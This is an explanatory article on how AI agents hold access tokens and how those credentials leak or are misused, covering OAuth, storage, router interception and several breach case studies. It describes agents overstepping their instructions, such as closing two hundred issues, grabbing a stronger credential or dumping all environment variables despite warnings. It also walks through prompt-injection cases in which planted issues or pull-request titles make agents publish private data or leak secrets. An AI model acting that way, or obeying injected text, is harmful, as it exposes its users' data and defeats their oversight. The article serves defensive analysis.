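# Credential theft and misuse when AI agents hold their own access tokens

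## What an access token is and how AI agents come to hold one

An access token is a string of characters that a program sends to an online service to show that it may read or change something there. It is one kind of credential, which is any data, such as a password, API key or private key, that lets its user act as an account or a service. An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools, together with the program that runs it. Agents need credentials for most of the work that people give them, because their tools reach email accounts, code hosts, cloud services and company databases, and almost all of these reject requests without a credential.

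Most access tokens work for anyone who has a copy. Companies have managed this weakness for decades, with some success, by keeping the copies few and well hidden. AI agents make it harder to manage because they read text that strangers wrote and then choose their own next step.

The example used throughout is a maintainer who keeps her software project's code on GitHub, a site that hosts code. Anyone with an account can file an "issue" there, usually a bug report or a request. She asks an agent to triage the issues by reading each new one, labeling it and pointing out duplicates. Before the agent can label anything, it must give GitHub some evidence that it has her permission.

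### How the agent gets its token

The OAuth standard gives a program, such as an AI agent, its own credential so that users don't have to share their passwords with it. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems with sharing a password. The program would have to store the password and could do everything the user's account can do. The user could shut the program out only by changing the password, which would also shut out every other program that uses it.

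The standard names four roles. The maintainer is the resource owner. The client is the program that wants access, here the one that runs the agent. The authorization server is the part of GitHub that checks who she is and issues tokens, and the resource server is the part that holds the repository and its issues. The usual route to a token, called the authorization code grant, goes like this:

1. The client sends the maintainer's browser to the authorization server, along with its own identifier, the permissions it wants and an address to return to.
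2. She logs in there and approves or refuses the request. The client never sees her password.
3. If she approves, the authorization server sends her browser back to the client with an authorization code.
4. The client sends the code straight to the authorization server and, if it has a secret of its own, uses it to prove its identity.
5. The authorization server checks the code and returns an access token, often with a refresh token for later.

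Exchanging a code for the token keeps the token out of the browser, where other software might see it. Hardt recommends that a code last ten minutes at most, and the server must refuse a code that someone presents twice.

Agents often reach a service through another program. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data, and the program that offers the tools is an MCP server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) assigns that server the OAuth role of resource server and the agent's side the role of client. The client also generates a random value before step 1, sends only a scrambled form of it, and reveals the original in step 4, so that a thief who intercepts only the code cannot redeem it. The MCP server may not pass the agent's token on to anyone else, so it needs a second credential if it works with GitHub on the maintainer's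 behalf.

These rules cover servers that the agent reaches over the web, and even for those servers authorization is optional. A server running on the user's own machine should instead take its credentials from its environment, the settings the operating system passes to a program when it starts.

Once the client has its token, it adds a line to every request:

`Authorization: Bearer mF_9.B5f-4.1JqM`

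The characters after "Bearer" are the token. GitHub's server checks that the token is valid and covers this repository's issues, then returns the list.

### Why a copy works as well as the original

*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), a companion standard on this type of token, defines a bearer token as one that any party holding it can use in the same ways as any other holder. The caller does not have to prove control of a cryptographic key. If a stranger finds the triage agent's token in a log and sends it from another country, the line in the request is identical, and the standard specifies no further test for the server to apply. Using a copied token from somewhere other than the place it was issued for is called replay.

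Jones and Hardt knew this and recommended encrypting every connection, keeping tokens out of web addresses (which end up in logs and browser histories), and issuing tokens that last an hour or less. Encryption stops eavesdropping on the network but doesn't protect a token that leaks from the machine at either end. The design drew early criticism from Eran Hammer, who had led the drafting of OAuth 2.0. He resigned in July 2012 and complained that the new version had dropped signatures and no longer tied a token to its client.

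These signatures rely on key pairs. The owner signs messages with a private key, which she keeps to herself, and gives out a public key that anyone can use to check the signatures. In RSA, a widely used scheme, a toy public key might be the numbers 33 and 3, and the private key 7. To sign the message 4, the owner computes 4⁷ = 16,384 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 16. To check the signature, the recipient computes 16³ = 4,096 and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, the original message, so the signature is valid. Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 × 11 can work out the private key. Real keys commonly use numbers of over six hundred digits, which nobody has publicly managed to factor, and the owner signs a short digest of the message rather than the message itself.

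Many authorization servers sign the tokens they issue. The token then carries its own details, such as the user, the permissions and the expiry date, and the resource server can check the signature without looking anything up. GitHub began moving one of its token types to a self-contained format in April 2026. But the issuer's signature proves only who made the token. A signed token can still be a bearer token, and a thief who copies it gets the signature too. Proving who is sending the token requires a second key pair, held by the client, as in the sender-constrained tokens that a later section explains.

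### The other credentials, and what a thief could do with them

An agent, or the company that runs it, may hold any of the following.

| Credential | What it is | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| API key | A fixed string that a service gives to an account or project, often with no expiry date | Use the service as that account, and run up its bill, until someone cancels the key |
| Personal access token | A string that a user creates so that programs can log in without her password | Do what she can do, within the permissions she gave it |
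| Access token | A string that an authorization server issues to a client, usually for limited purposes and a limited time | Act within those limits until the token expires or someone cancels it |
| Refresh token | A longer-lived string that a client exchanges for new access tokens | Keep getting new access tokens, after passing any check on the client's identity |
| Session cookie | A string that a website leaves in the browser after a login | Use the site as the logged-in user, usually without a password or second factor |
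| Client secret | The client program's own password | Pose as the client to the authorization server |
| Issuer signing key | The key with which an authorization server signs tokens | Make new tokens for any user, with any permissions and any expiry date |

A refresh token's value to a thief depends on the type of client it was issued to. Hardt divides clients into confidential ones, which run on a guarded server and can store a secret safely, and public ones, such as an application on the user's laptop, whose built-in secrets anyone can extract. A refresh token stolen from a confidential client is of little use without the client secret, and the company can block a whole batch of stolen refresh tokens by changing that secret. A coding agent on a developer's laptop is normally a public client, so it lacks this protection, but its refresh token may work only once. Under GitHub's *Refreshing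 user access tokens*, each use of a refresh token invalidates it and returns a new one. If a thief uses the token first, the agent's copy stops working, which at least gives the owner a chance to notice the theft.

A thief who has the issuer signing key can forge tokens that a resource server cannot tell from real ones if it checks only signatures. Every other credential in the table gives access to one account or one application.

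### Scope, audience, expiry and revocation

Four limits determine how much harm a stolen token can do.

A token's scope is the set of actions and data it permits. The triage agent needs to read and edit issues in one repository. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* describes two kinds of token. The newer "fine-grained" kind can grant only the access the agent needs, while the older "classic" kind covers every repository the user owns or can access in her organizations. GitHub recommends fine-grained tokens. However, some tasks still require a classic token, such as writing to a public repository that belongs to strangers, so an agent can easily end up with the wider one.

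A token's audience is the service that should accept it. If tokens weren't limited to an audience, a dishonest service could take a token that a client sent it and use it at another service. MCP clients must name the server they want a token for, and MCP servers must reject tokens meant for other servers.

Access tokens vary widely in how long they last. At GitHub, a token for automated jobs expires when the job ends, a token for installed apps lasts an hour, a token for apps acting on a user's behalf lasts eight hours, and refresh tokens last six months. Classic personal access tokens are long-lived. The tokens GitHub issues to its older type of OAuth application are too, so a token obtained through a standard OAuth exchange can still be valid for months.

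Revoking a token means cancelling it before it expires. The maintainer can withdraw her approval of an app at any time, and GitHub automatically cancels a personal access token that turns up in a public repository. But an organization's owners can only ban classic tokens, not see or cancel a particular member's token, and nobody can manually revoke the token for automated jobs. Even when a token can be revoked, revoking it helps only after somebody has noticed the theft.

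### Where the secret sits

The language model does not need to see the token. It can write a tool call, such as a request to label issue 12 as a bug, and the surrounding program can add the token before sending the request. Whether the token stays hidden from the model depends on where someone stored it.

An agent's access token is often kept in a configuration file. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes the usual arrangement. The user gives a long-lived API key to the application that hosts the agent, and the application keeps the key in a file and passes it to the MCP server as an environment variable or a command-line argument. Trail of Bits found this pattern in the official servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab. Other programs running under the same user account can often read the file, and a program that the server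 starts normally inherits the server's environment variables.

The secret may also sit with the tool server, in its code or settings. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* rates the client as the safer place in theory, if it fetches a fresh OAuth token and keeps it in an encrypted store. With a hosted agent, the hosting company holds the secret. Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* reports that customers who connect outside products to Microsoft's Security Copilot hand over passwords, API keys or client secrets, which Microsoft stores on its own servers. A thief who breaks into such a store gets many customers' credentials at once.

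The worst place for a secret is the model's context, the text the model reads. A secret gets there when a user pastes a key into the conversation or the agent opens a file that contains one. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) lists conversation histories, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages as places where copies then accumulate, all before the agent has made a request with the key. A credential broker, a separate program that adds the secret to the request, keeps it out of the context.

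*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) provides the best-known figures on which credentials agents' tools use. Astrix, a company that sells tools for managing such credentials, published it on 15 October 2025. Skverer's team collected 5,205 open-source repositories from GitHub and had a language model read each one's README file, which explains how to install and use the software. About 88% of servers needed credentials, 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth. Servers received 79% of the API keys through environment variables.

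These numbers are less reliable than they look. About 30% of the repositories were not real MCP servers, so the percentages probably describe fewer than 4,000 servers, though Skverer does not give the base. He also doubts the 88% figure because he thinks the model classified this poorly, and the model could not identify the credential type in 26.4% of servers. Nobody checked the code itself or counted users. The figure for environment variables partly reflects the MCP rules, which direct local servers to use them. Still, among servers whose credential type the model could identify, static secrets outnumbered OAuth by about six to one, and only a great deal of misclassification would reverse that. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a separate industry survey that also suggests static secrets are common, with 45.6% of organizations running agents on shared API keys.

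### What is different about an agent

A conventional script that labels issues would need the same token, but its author decides in advance which requests it will make. Any extra permissions mostly go unused unless someone steals the token. An agent, by contrast, might take any action the token permits. Otsuka and colleagues note that a credential can verify what an agent is without guaranteeing what it will do.

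*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), a proposed design for agents' logins, lists three more specific differences. Agents read untrusted text as part of their job, start other programs whose behavior the agents' own safeguards do not monitor, and act at machine speed with no human checking each step.

The untrusted text matters most because it allows prompt injection, in which an agent obeys text in material it reads as if it were an instruction from its user. Suppose a stranger files an issue that asks the agent to copy a file from a private repository into a public comment. The model receives the maintainer's request and the stranger's issue in one stream of text, with no hard boundary between the command and the material to be read. If the agent complies and the token covers both repositories, GitHub accepts the request because the token is valid and the action is permitted. *API Secrets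 Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* recounts that Greshake and colleagues demonstrated such attacks on real applications, and that later test suites found that agents with tools remain vulnerable over longer tasks.

### Leak, misuse and hand-over

Three different things can go wrong with the triage agent's token.

A **leak** exposes the token's value to people who shouldn't have it. For example, the agent might quote the token in a public comment while explaining an error, and anyone who read the comment could then use the token from anywhere.

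**Misuse** means that the agent itself uses the token beyond what the maintainer permitted. For example, she asks it to label issues, and it closes two hundred old ones to shorten the list. No one else obtains the token, and the agent doesn't exceed its scope, since GitHub's permission to edit issues also covers closing them. Her instructions are narrower than that scope, but GitHub never receives them.

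In a **hand-over**, the agent gives another party the token or the use of it. It might pass the token to a second agent that it launched to look for duplicates. It might also keep the token but use it to carry out requests that a stranger leaves in a comment, which gives the stranger the token's access without revealing the token.

The cause of a failure is separate from its type. A *compromised* agent is one that an outsider steers, for example through prompt injection. A *misaligned* agent acts against the wishes of its principals, the people it works for, without any outsider prompting it. Similarly, a US government request for information in the Federal Register (2026) separates attacks on agents from the risk that "uncompromised models" cause harm by pursuing the wrong objectives or by specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of a goal in a way nobody intended. NIST, the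 US standards institute, says the second risk exists even without adversarial inputs. The agent doesn't have to be malicious. It might use a stronger credential it happened to find because its own could not finish the job.

Either kind of agent can produce any of the three failures, and GitHub's records may not show which kind was responsible. Two hundred closed issues look the same in the log whether a stranger requested the closures in a comment or the agent decided on them by itself. To find out, the maintainer would need a record of what the agent had read beforehand.

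## How credentials leak out of a running agent

Once an agent can read a secret, copies of it tend to multiply. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, by Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues at Corvic AI, divides the path from a stored key to a break-in into five stages: introduction, propagation, trigger, execution and persistence. Corvic makes a vault for agents' credentials, so it benefits if the problem looks serious, but the stages are still useful for working out where the copies are and who can read them.

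### The five stages

Suppose the triage agent reports a login error, and the maintainer pastes her GitHub token into the conversation to fix it. Here the conversation introduces the secret, but one can also enter through a prompt template, a source file, a notebook, a tool definition or the configuration of an MCP server. After she pastes the token, the only copies are on her own machine, where she and the programs running under her account can read them.

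To choose each action, an agent's program usually sends the whole conversation so far to the company that runs the model, so a token in the conversation is sent again at every step. Logs and the agent's other records also pick up copies. The possible readers then include the model provider, any company that relays the traffic, colleagues who can open the logs, and everyone who can see a repository where the agent saves its code. Deleting every copy is hard because most of these systems are designed to store and retrieve text.

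The trigger is the event that causes a stored copy of the token to be disclosed or misused. It may be a prompt injection, a malicious reply from a tool, a user who persuades the agent to reveal its hidden instructions, or an ordinary mistake. If the agent quotes the token in a public comment, anyone can read it. Researchers have studied this stage more than the others but have not found a reliable defense. Kenney and colleagues cite a comparison of ten defenses against prompt injection, none of which proved robust.

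In execution, the agent or a thief uses the token by sending it to GitHub in a request, and GitHub acts on the request. GitHub receives a copy of the token, but this matters little because GitHub issued it. The harm depends on what the token's scope permits.

Persistence means that the copies outlast the conversation. A long-lived token in an old log remains usable until it expires or someone revokes it.

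If the secret never enters text that the model reads, the introduction and propagation stages mostly disappear. The same researchers tested a vault built on that idea. Execution remains a problem, because an agent that holds no secret can still request a destructive action that its connection allows. The five-stage chain also leaves out theft by a company that relays the agent's traffic, which can copy a token during propagation and use it immediately, without any trigger inside the agent. Researchers caught people doing this in two studies from 2026, described below.

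### Accidents

An agent can leak credentials without being attacked. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak*, reported on a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review and instead collected all of the computer's environment variables, including live passwords. Over ten sessions, it repeatedly read whole configuration files and exposed production passwords and human-resources tokens.

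The assistant probably needed only a line or two from those files. But reading a whole file is the easy way to find one setting, and doing so puts every password in the file into the model's context. The assistant did it again despite warnings, which Udinmwen links to agents' lack of institutional memory. The story relies partly on the assistant's confession, which is weaker evidence than a log because models sometimes give false accounts of what they did.

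A convenience feature in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has led to credential leaks. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) explains how. Claude Code asks for permission before it runs most commands. If the user tells it not to ask again, it saves a rule in a settings file inside the project. The rule is sometimes a general pattern and sometimes the exact command, including any password in it. Anyone who publishes the project with that file also publishes any passwords saved there.

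Claude Code tries to prevent this by telling git, the program that tracks changes to the code, to ignore the file. That instruction applies only on the user's own computer and has no effect on a file git already tracks. Apiiro, a software security company, searched public GitHub and found 104,185 copies of the file. Of these, 1,122 (about 1.1%) held at least one secret, and Apiiro counted 1,379 different secrets in total. More than a third of the secrets gave direct access to a database.

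Apiiro also found that in half of the affected repositories, the file had been public for at least 217 days. Deleting it does not help much, because git keeps old versions. Apiiro found 734 more secrets that appeared only in old versions. It also found 211 forks, which are copies of a repository under someone else's account, that carried the same secrets as the originals. Apiiro did not test whether the secrets still worked, but one company it notified confirmed that its key had been live. The only complete remedy is to replace every credential the file has ever held.

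MCP configuration files account for a tiny part of the secrets exposed on GitHub. Ganesan cites a 2026 survey by GitGuardian, which sells software for detecting leaked secrets. The survey found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub repositories in 2025, and secrets for AI services were up 81% from the year before. It found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 (about 9%) were valid.

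GitGuardian's totals depend on its detectors, which can miss a secret in an unfamiliar format or count a dummy password from a tutorial as real. Kenney and colleagues call the company's 2024 count of 23.8 million a vendor measurement and "not a census," because the result also depends on how the company defines a secret and handles duplicates. Some of the growth since then could come from better detectors or from more code to scan. The survey also covers only public code, so it misses secrets that leak through a conversation, a log or a relay. The 2,117 valid secrets are the most reliable of these figures because a stranger could have used each one, though a valid secret doesn't prove that anyone stole it.

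GitGuardian also reported that 3.2% of commits (sets of changes saved to a project's history) made with an AI assistant leaked a secret, against a baseline of 1.5%. This does not show that the assistants caused the extra leaks. People may use assistants more for new projects that connect to many outside services and therefore contain more keys. Less experienced developers may rely on assistants more. Assisted commits may also be longer. If they were twice as long, and each line was equally likely to contain a secret, the expected rate would be about 3%, which would explain nearly the whole gap. Outside observers can usually identify an assisted commit only if it is labeled, so the baseline probably includes some assisted commits.

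Apiiro has somewhat more direct evidence that an agent contributes. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories it traced, a commit that listed Claude as a co-author had changed the settings file. Apiiro infers that Claude itself often commits the file, but those commits did not necessarily add the secret.

### Prompt injection

The agent in the 2025 GitHub MCP case did much the same work as the triage agent. A malicious issue in a public repository caused it to read the user's private repositories and publish their contents in a public pull request (a proposed code change). Ganesan traces the failure to a single token that covered every repository the user could reach.

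This was a hand-over because the outsider used the token through the agent without ever seeing it. Hiding the token from the model would therefore have changed nothing. If the token had been limited to the public repository, the agent would have had nothing private to publish.

The 2026 case known as Comment and Control involved coding agents that run as automated jobs on a code host, for example to review each proposed change. Such a job often has the repository's secrets in its environment so that it can test or release the software. A crafted pull request title hijacked several of these agents, and they leaked the secrets through the code host.

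Companies often contain an agent by blocking its connections to unfamiliar addresses, which would not have closed this exit route because these agents had to write to the code host to do their job. According to Ganesan, the leak happened because the secrets were in the agents' environment whether or not the task required them, and because the agents treated a stranger's text as instructions.

Ganesan also describes exploits from 2025 and 2026 in which crafted branch names caused coding agents to send out tokens, and settings files inside a repository bypassed the prompts that ask whether the user trusts a project. The safeguards ran inside the agent they were meant to restrict, so the contents of a repository could disable them. A check that runs in a separate program, or at the service that receives the request, does not have this weakness.

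Ganesan chose these incidents because each illustrates a different way to fail, and uses them to support a proposed design. They establish that the routes work but not how often attackers take them. (The remaining incidents on Ganesan's list involve malicious packages on developers' machines, which belong with the large thefts covered in the next section.)

### Companies between the agent and the model

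Many agents reach models through a router, a service that gives access to many models at a single address, instead of contacting a model's developer directly. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes the usual arrangement. The agent's program logs in to the router with a credential the router issued. The router picks an account at a model provider, attaches that account's key to the request, forwards it and passes the reply back.

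Encryption protects the traffic on its way to the router and from there to the provider. In between, the router decrypts it and can read everything, including the user's request, the files the agent opened, the output of its tools and any secrets among them. Routers also buy access from other routers. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) gives an example of a chain of four companies, ending with the inference provider, whose computers run the model. The customer chose only the first company.

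#### The Dragos decoys

Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, tested whether anyone was reading this traffic. Moore (2026) reported the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks*. Between July and November 2026, the team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services, each containing a unique link and decoy credentials. Some of the decoys were keys to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. These keys were real, but they opened only empty accounts that logged every attempt to use them (KBY Technologies, *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, 2026). Because each decoy was unique, the team could trace any attempt to use one back to the prompt somebody had read, and to the model, router and privacy setting that prompt had gone through.

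Strangers used the decoys, and Dragos concluded that attackers had been stealing data from three inference providers without the providers' knowledge. The earliest theft began in mid-July. On the largest theft, The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that Dragos sent a couple of hundred AWS keys to one provider during a few short periods in late October, and that the thief took every request sent in those periods. In some cases the thief tried the keys within hours, then searched the accounts for data and more secrets and attempted to set up lasting access.

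At the other two providers, some of the stolen requests carried a "Zero Data Retention" flag, which tells the provider not to store the prompt. The flag could not have stopped a thief who copied requests as they arrived. Dragos thinks this happened in the largest theft, because some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran.

Other prompts leaked without a break-in because sellers on one marketplace for model access offered the lowest prices, turned on logging and collected their customers' requests. One person on a home connection in France took passwords from two of the prompts and manually tried to log in with them. The same person also tried several AWS keys. One of these keys had reached the marketplace through a router that forwarded some of its traffic there without telling customers.

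Dragos also found that the systems of a Chinese AI lab, which it did not name, had opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to the lab's models. These included about two-thirds of the prompts marked for no data collection or zero retention. An opened link is weaker evidence of theft than a used key, because a security scanner may open links automatically. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, gave that explanation for its own systems in a notice of 24 November, summarized in *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). The company said that its security monitoring had extracted links from forwarded requests and visited some of them, and that it found no sign, apart from those visits, that prompts or responses had reached third parties.

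Dragos also saw activity that a scanner does not explain. Twenty-four days after the team sent one prompt, someone posted its link in a workplace chat, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the link's first eight characters, so whoever posted it must have had access to a stored copy.

In response to the study, OpenRouter, a large router, announced on 22 November that it had removed three providers. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), OpenRouter added that it had withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, the entry points that providers offer for particular models, and had notified customers who might be affected. It also said that the findings did not show a breach of OpenRouter itself. Neither company has said whether the removed providers are the three that Dragos found to be breached.

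Dragos has not named the breached providers, so outsiders cannot check its conclusions about them. Its account of where the thief intercepted the requests is an inference. The count of three is a minimum, because a thief who copied prompts but never tried the decoys would have left no trace. The study can't show how many real credentials the thieves obtained, since it tracked only planted secrets. Dragos considers it almost certain that the thieves copied real customers' requests along with its own.

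#### The router study

*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on real credentials as well as decoys. The University of California researchers bought access to 28 routers from online shops and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They ran a coding agent through each router in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it could do no damage, and executed every command that came back. They also exposed decoy credentials to the routers. According to the definition Crosley quotes from the paper, a decoy counted as used only if the researchers could attribute later AWS activity to it.

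| What the researchers observed | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone used a decoy AWS credential after it passed through the router | 0 | 17 |
| Someone emptied a decoy cryptocurrency account | 0 | 1 |
| The router replaced the model's command with a malicious one | 1 | 8 |

The zeros for paid routers are weak evidence that those routers are safe. Strangers used decoys from about 4% of the free routers, and if the rate for paid routers were the same, a sample of 28 would contain no cases about 30% of the time. The result also doesn't prove that the operators of those 17 free routers stole the decoys, since a router may pass its traffic to others further along the chain.

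A router that puts a malicious command in the model's reply can direct an agent without knowing any of its credentials. The agent normally runs whatever command appears in the reply, and a coding agent runs it with the developer's own access. One of the nine malicious routers behaved normally for its first 50 requests, so brief tests may not reveal them.

To see what real agents send, the researchers set up relays with deliberately weak security on 20 web domains and 20 internet addresses. Other people built these relays into working routes, which brought in traffic from strangers' agents. That traffic included 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from 398 projects or machines, and those sessions exposed 99 different credentials. In 401 of the sessions, the agent was running commands without asking for approval. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*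 also describes a test in which the researchers leaked one of their own OpenAI keys in groups that share such access. More than seven Codex sessions then used that key, and at least one contained several credentials.

The 99 credentials are the best evidence here that working agents put usable secrets into their traffic, but they don't show how common this is among agents in general. These users were on an insecure route, perhaps through cheap resellers, and may have been less careful than most. The researchers drew their sample of routers largely from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities and excluded enterprise services. Like the Dragos study, the test for theft cannot detect secrets that are stolen but not yet used, so a router that copies a secret and saves it for later looks exactly like an honest one.

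A company can avoid unknown operators by running its own router, but it must then protect the provider keys the router holds. Crosley describes a flaw in LiteLLM, a widely used open-source router, that let any logged-in user make the router send its provider keys to a destination they chose. LiteLLM's developers released fixes in August 2026.

### Copying the token or directing the agent

The routes differ in what they give an outsider. Some leak the token's value, and others hand over only its use.

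| Route | What the outsider gets |
|---|---|
| An agent saves or commits a secret where others can read it | The value |
| A prompt injection makes the agent reveal secrets, as in Comment and Control | The value |
| A router, or a thief inside a provider, copies the agent's traffic | The value of any secret in that traffic |
| A prompt injection makes the agent fetch and publish private data, as in the GitHub MCP case | Use of the token, through the agent |
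| A router replaces the model's commands | Use of the agent's access, and the value of any secret the new command can read |

Defenses often work against only one of these. Liu and colleagues propose that model providers sign their replies, so that an agent can detect a command that a router has changed. The signature doesn't protect a secret in the request, which the router has already read. Holder binding, which ties a token to a private key, would make a copied token useless to a thief who lacks the key. But in the GitHub MCP case, the requests came from the right agent with the right token, so a check on the sender would have let them through.

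## Large thefts of tokens from companies and developer machines

Thieves get far more credentials by breaking into places that store many of them than from a running agent, which usually leaks only a few secrets at a time. In 2025 and 2026, those places were mostly programmers' computers, browsers on malware-infected machines, and companies that store tokens for their customers. Few of these thefts depended on a mistake by an agent. Agents add to the problem because each service connected to an agent creates another stored credential, and because access to AI models now costs enough to be worth stealing.

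### Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. It connects to a company's other systems, especially Salesforce, where many businesses keep their customer records. Each connection gives Drift OAuth tokens that allow access to that company's data. Salesloft, the sales-software firm that owns Drift, stored these tokens for all of its customers.

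An investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, found that the thief began with Salesloft's GitHub account (SecurityWeek, 2025). Between March and June 2025, the thief used that access to download code and add a guest user. The thief then got into the part of Amazon's cloud where Drift ran and copied the customers' tokens. CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft did not explain how the thief had entered the GitHub account.

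Google researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thief used the tokens to export large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, from as early as 8 August until at least 18 August. On 9 August the thief also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

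On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens, so the thief had up to twelve days in the Salesforce accounts. The email tokens may have stayed usable for longer. Google confirmed that they had been stolen only on 28 August, 19 days after the thief used them, and revoked them in response.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. That figure is often given as the number of victims, but it counts companies that might have lost data. By September, 22 companies had publicly confirmed that the theft affected them (The Hacker News, 2025). The true number is probably well above 22, since many companies would rather not announce a breach, but nobody has published a confirmed total.

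Larsen and colleagues think the thief mainly wanted more credentials. The exported data included support cases, and the thief searched it for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a cloud database service. Revoking Drift's tokens did not disable these other credentials. Each victim had to work out which secrets its staff and customers had typed into Salesforce over the years and replace them. The thief had deleted the query jobs, but the logs survived, so victims could still check which data the thief had taken.

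The company behind Drift held working tokens for hundreds of other companies, so a single break-in was enough to reach them all. The attackers did not need to trick Drift's language model, and an ordinary chat widget with the same connections would have exposed its customers in the same way.

The stolen refresh tokens should have been of little use without Salesloft's client secret, but a thief who gets into the servers where a company uses its refresh tokens may find the secret there too. Larsen and colleagues do not say whether that happened here, or whether access tokens alone were enough.

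### Klue

A similar theft in June 2026 ended much sooner. Klue sells companies market intelligence about their competitors, and its product connects to its customers' Salesforce accounts and other business tools. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) reports the findings of CrowdStrike, the security firm Klue hired. On 11 June a thief used a stolen GitHub personal access token to add code to Klue's integration service, and that code collected the customers' access and refresh tokens. Salesforce noticed suspicious activity and told Klue on 12 June. The same morning, Klue shut down the affected servers, disabled the GitHub token and replaced the OAuth credentials.

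The published accounts disagree about the first credential. Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026) reports that Huntress, a security company and one of the victims, described it as a long-dormant API credential from an abandoned prototype. FINRA, the US brokerage regulator, called it a service-account credential in its *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026). These may be loose descriptions of the same thing. CrowdStrike's account is the safest to rely on because CrowdStrike finished its work later and had access to all of Klue's systems. However, it could not establish how the thief had obtained the GitHub token.

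The thief's code could collect tokens for services including Salesforce, HubSpot, SharePoint, Zoom, Google Drive and Slack, according to Help Net Security. A group calling itself Icarus then tried to extort the affected companies. CRN's *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* reports that Huntress had business contacts, price quotes and sales correspondence stolen but found no sign that anyone had compromised its customers' credentials. Klue did not say how many companies were affected, and it reported no AI agent involvement on either the attacker's or the victims' side.

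ThaiCERT's *Salesforce Disables Klue Integration After OAuth Token Theft Affects Some Customer Data* (2026) records that Salesforce then disabled Klue's integration entirely on 17 June. Klue banned GitHub personal access tokens across the company, including the fine-grained kind that GitHub recommends, and moved to credentials that expire automatically.

### The October 2026 break-ins

In the autumn of 2026, thieves targeted companies that host software for AI developers. In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) of the cloud security company Wiz listed nine such companies that had disclosed incidents during October, and added three more in the first days of November. They describe a series of attacks carried out with AI agents, leading to "LLMjacking", the use of stolen credentials to run AI models at the owner's expense. Wiz has not confirmed that the same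 people carried out all the attacks, according to Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026), which draws on reporting by BleepingComputer.

In four of the cases, the exposed credentials belonged to customers:

| Company | When | What the intruder could reach | Customers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode Console | Night of 16 October; start unknown | Keys for AI providers | 1.4% of Console users |
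| Railway | 20 to 21 October, about 26 hours | Environment variables | Up to about 100,000 workspaces |
| Northflank | 30 October; start undisclosed | Environment variables | Undisclosed |
| Trigger.dev | Disclosed 1 November | Environment variables | "A subset of organizations" |

API keys, which developers commonly keep in environment variables, are harder to cancel in bulk than the tokens stolen from Drift and Klue. Salesloft and Klue could have their OAuth connections cut off for every customer at once. But an API key that a customer pasted into a hosting service belongs to the customer's account with another provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. It usually keeps working until the customer or that provider cancels it, even if the hosting company has expelled the intruder.

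#### OpenCode Console

OpenCode makes an open-source coding agent. Its optional hosted service, Console, is a credential broker that stores a team's keys for AI providers and adds them to requests, so the team's members can use the models without seeing the keys. This reduces the number of copies on people's laptops but puts many teams' keys in one place. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reports that an intruder reached one of the company's legacy systems on 16 October. Keys that users kept on their own machines were not at risk.

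OpenCode emailed the affected users the next morning and told them to revoke their keys with each provider. Deleting a key from Console would not have been enough, because the provider would still accept a copy. A spending limit set in Console would not have limited a thief's spending either, because the thief's requests would not pass through Console.

Several users reported charges of $168 to $1,700 for requests they had not made. OpenCode has said only that the keys "may have been exposed", so the link between the break-in and these charges rests on what the users reported. OpenCode has not said how many people 1.4% represents or described the intruder as an AI agent.

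#### Railway

*Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), from the cloud hosting company Railway, gives the fullest account of any break-in in the series. At 07:28 UTC on 20 October, the attacker used an unknown flaw in the system that builds customers' software and obtained a credential that the build servers used to log in to other internal systems. An alert about odd requests reached an engineer at 13:58. Railway revoked the credential at 17:28, ten hours after the attacker first used the flaw.

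The credential was supposed to authorize only building software, but Railway's internal task scheduler accepted it as coming from a trusted client and let the attacker read records of other builds, some of which contained customers' secrets. The attacker also copied the company's source code before Railway revoked the credential, and used the code to find another way in. Railway expelled the attacker at 09:24 on 21 October. That evening it cancelled every user's session and token on its platform.

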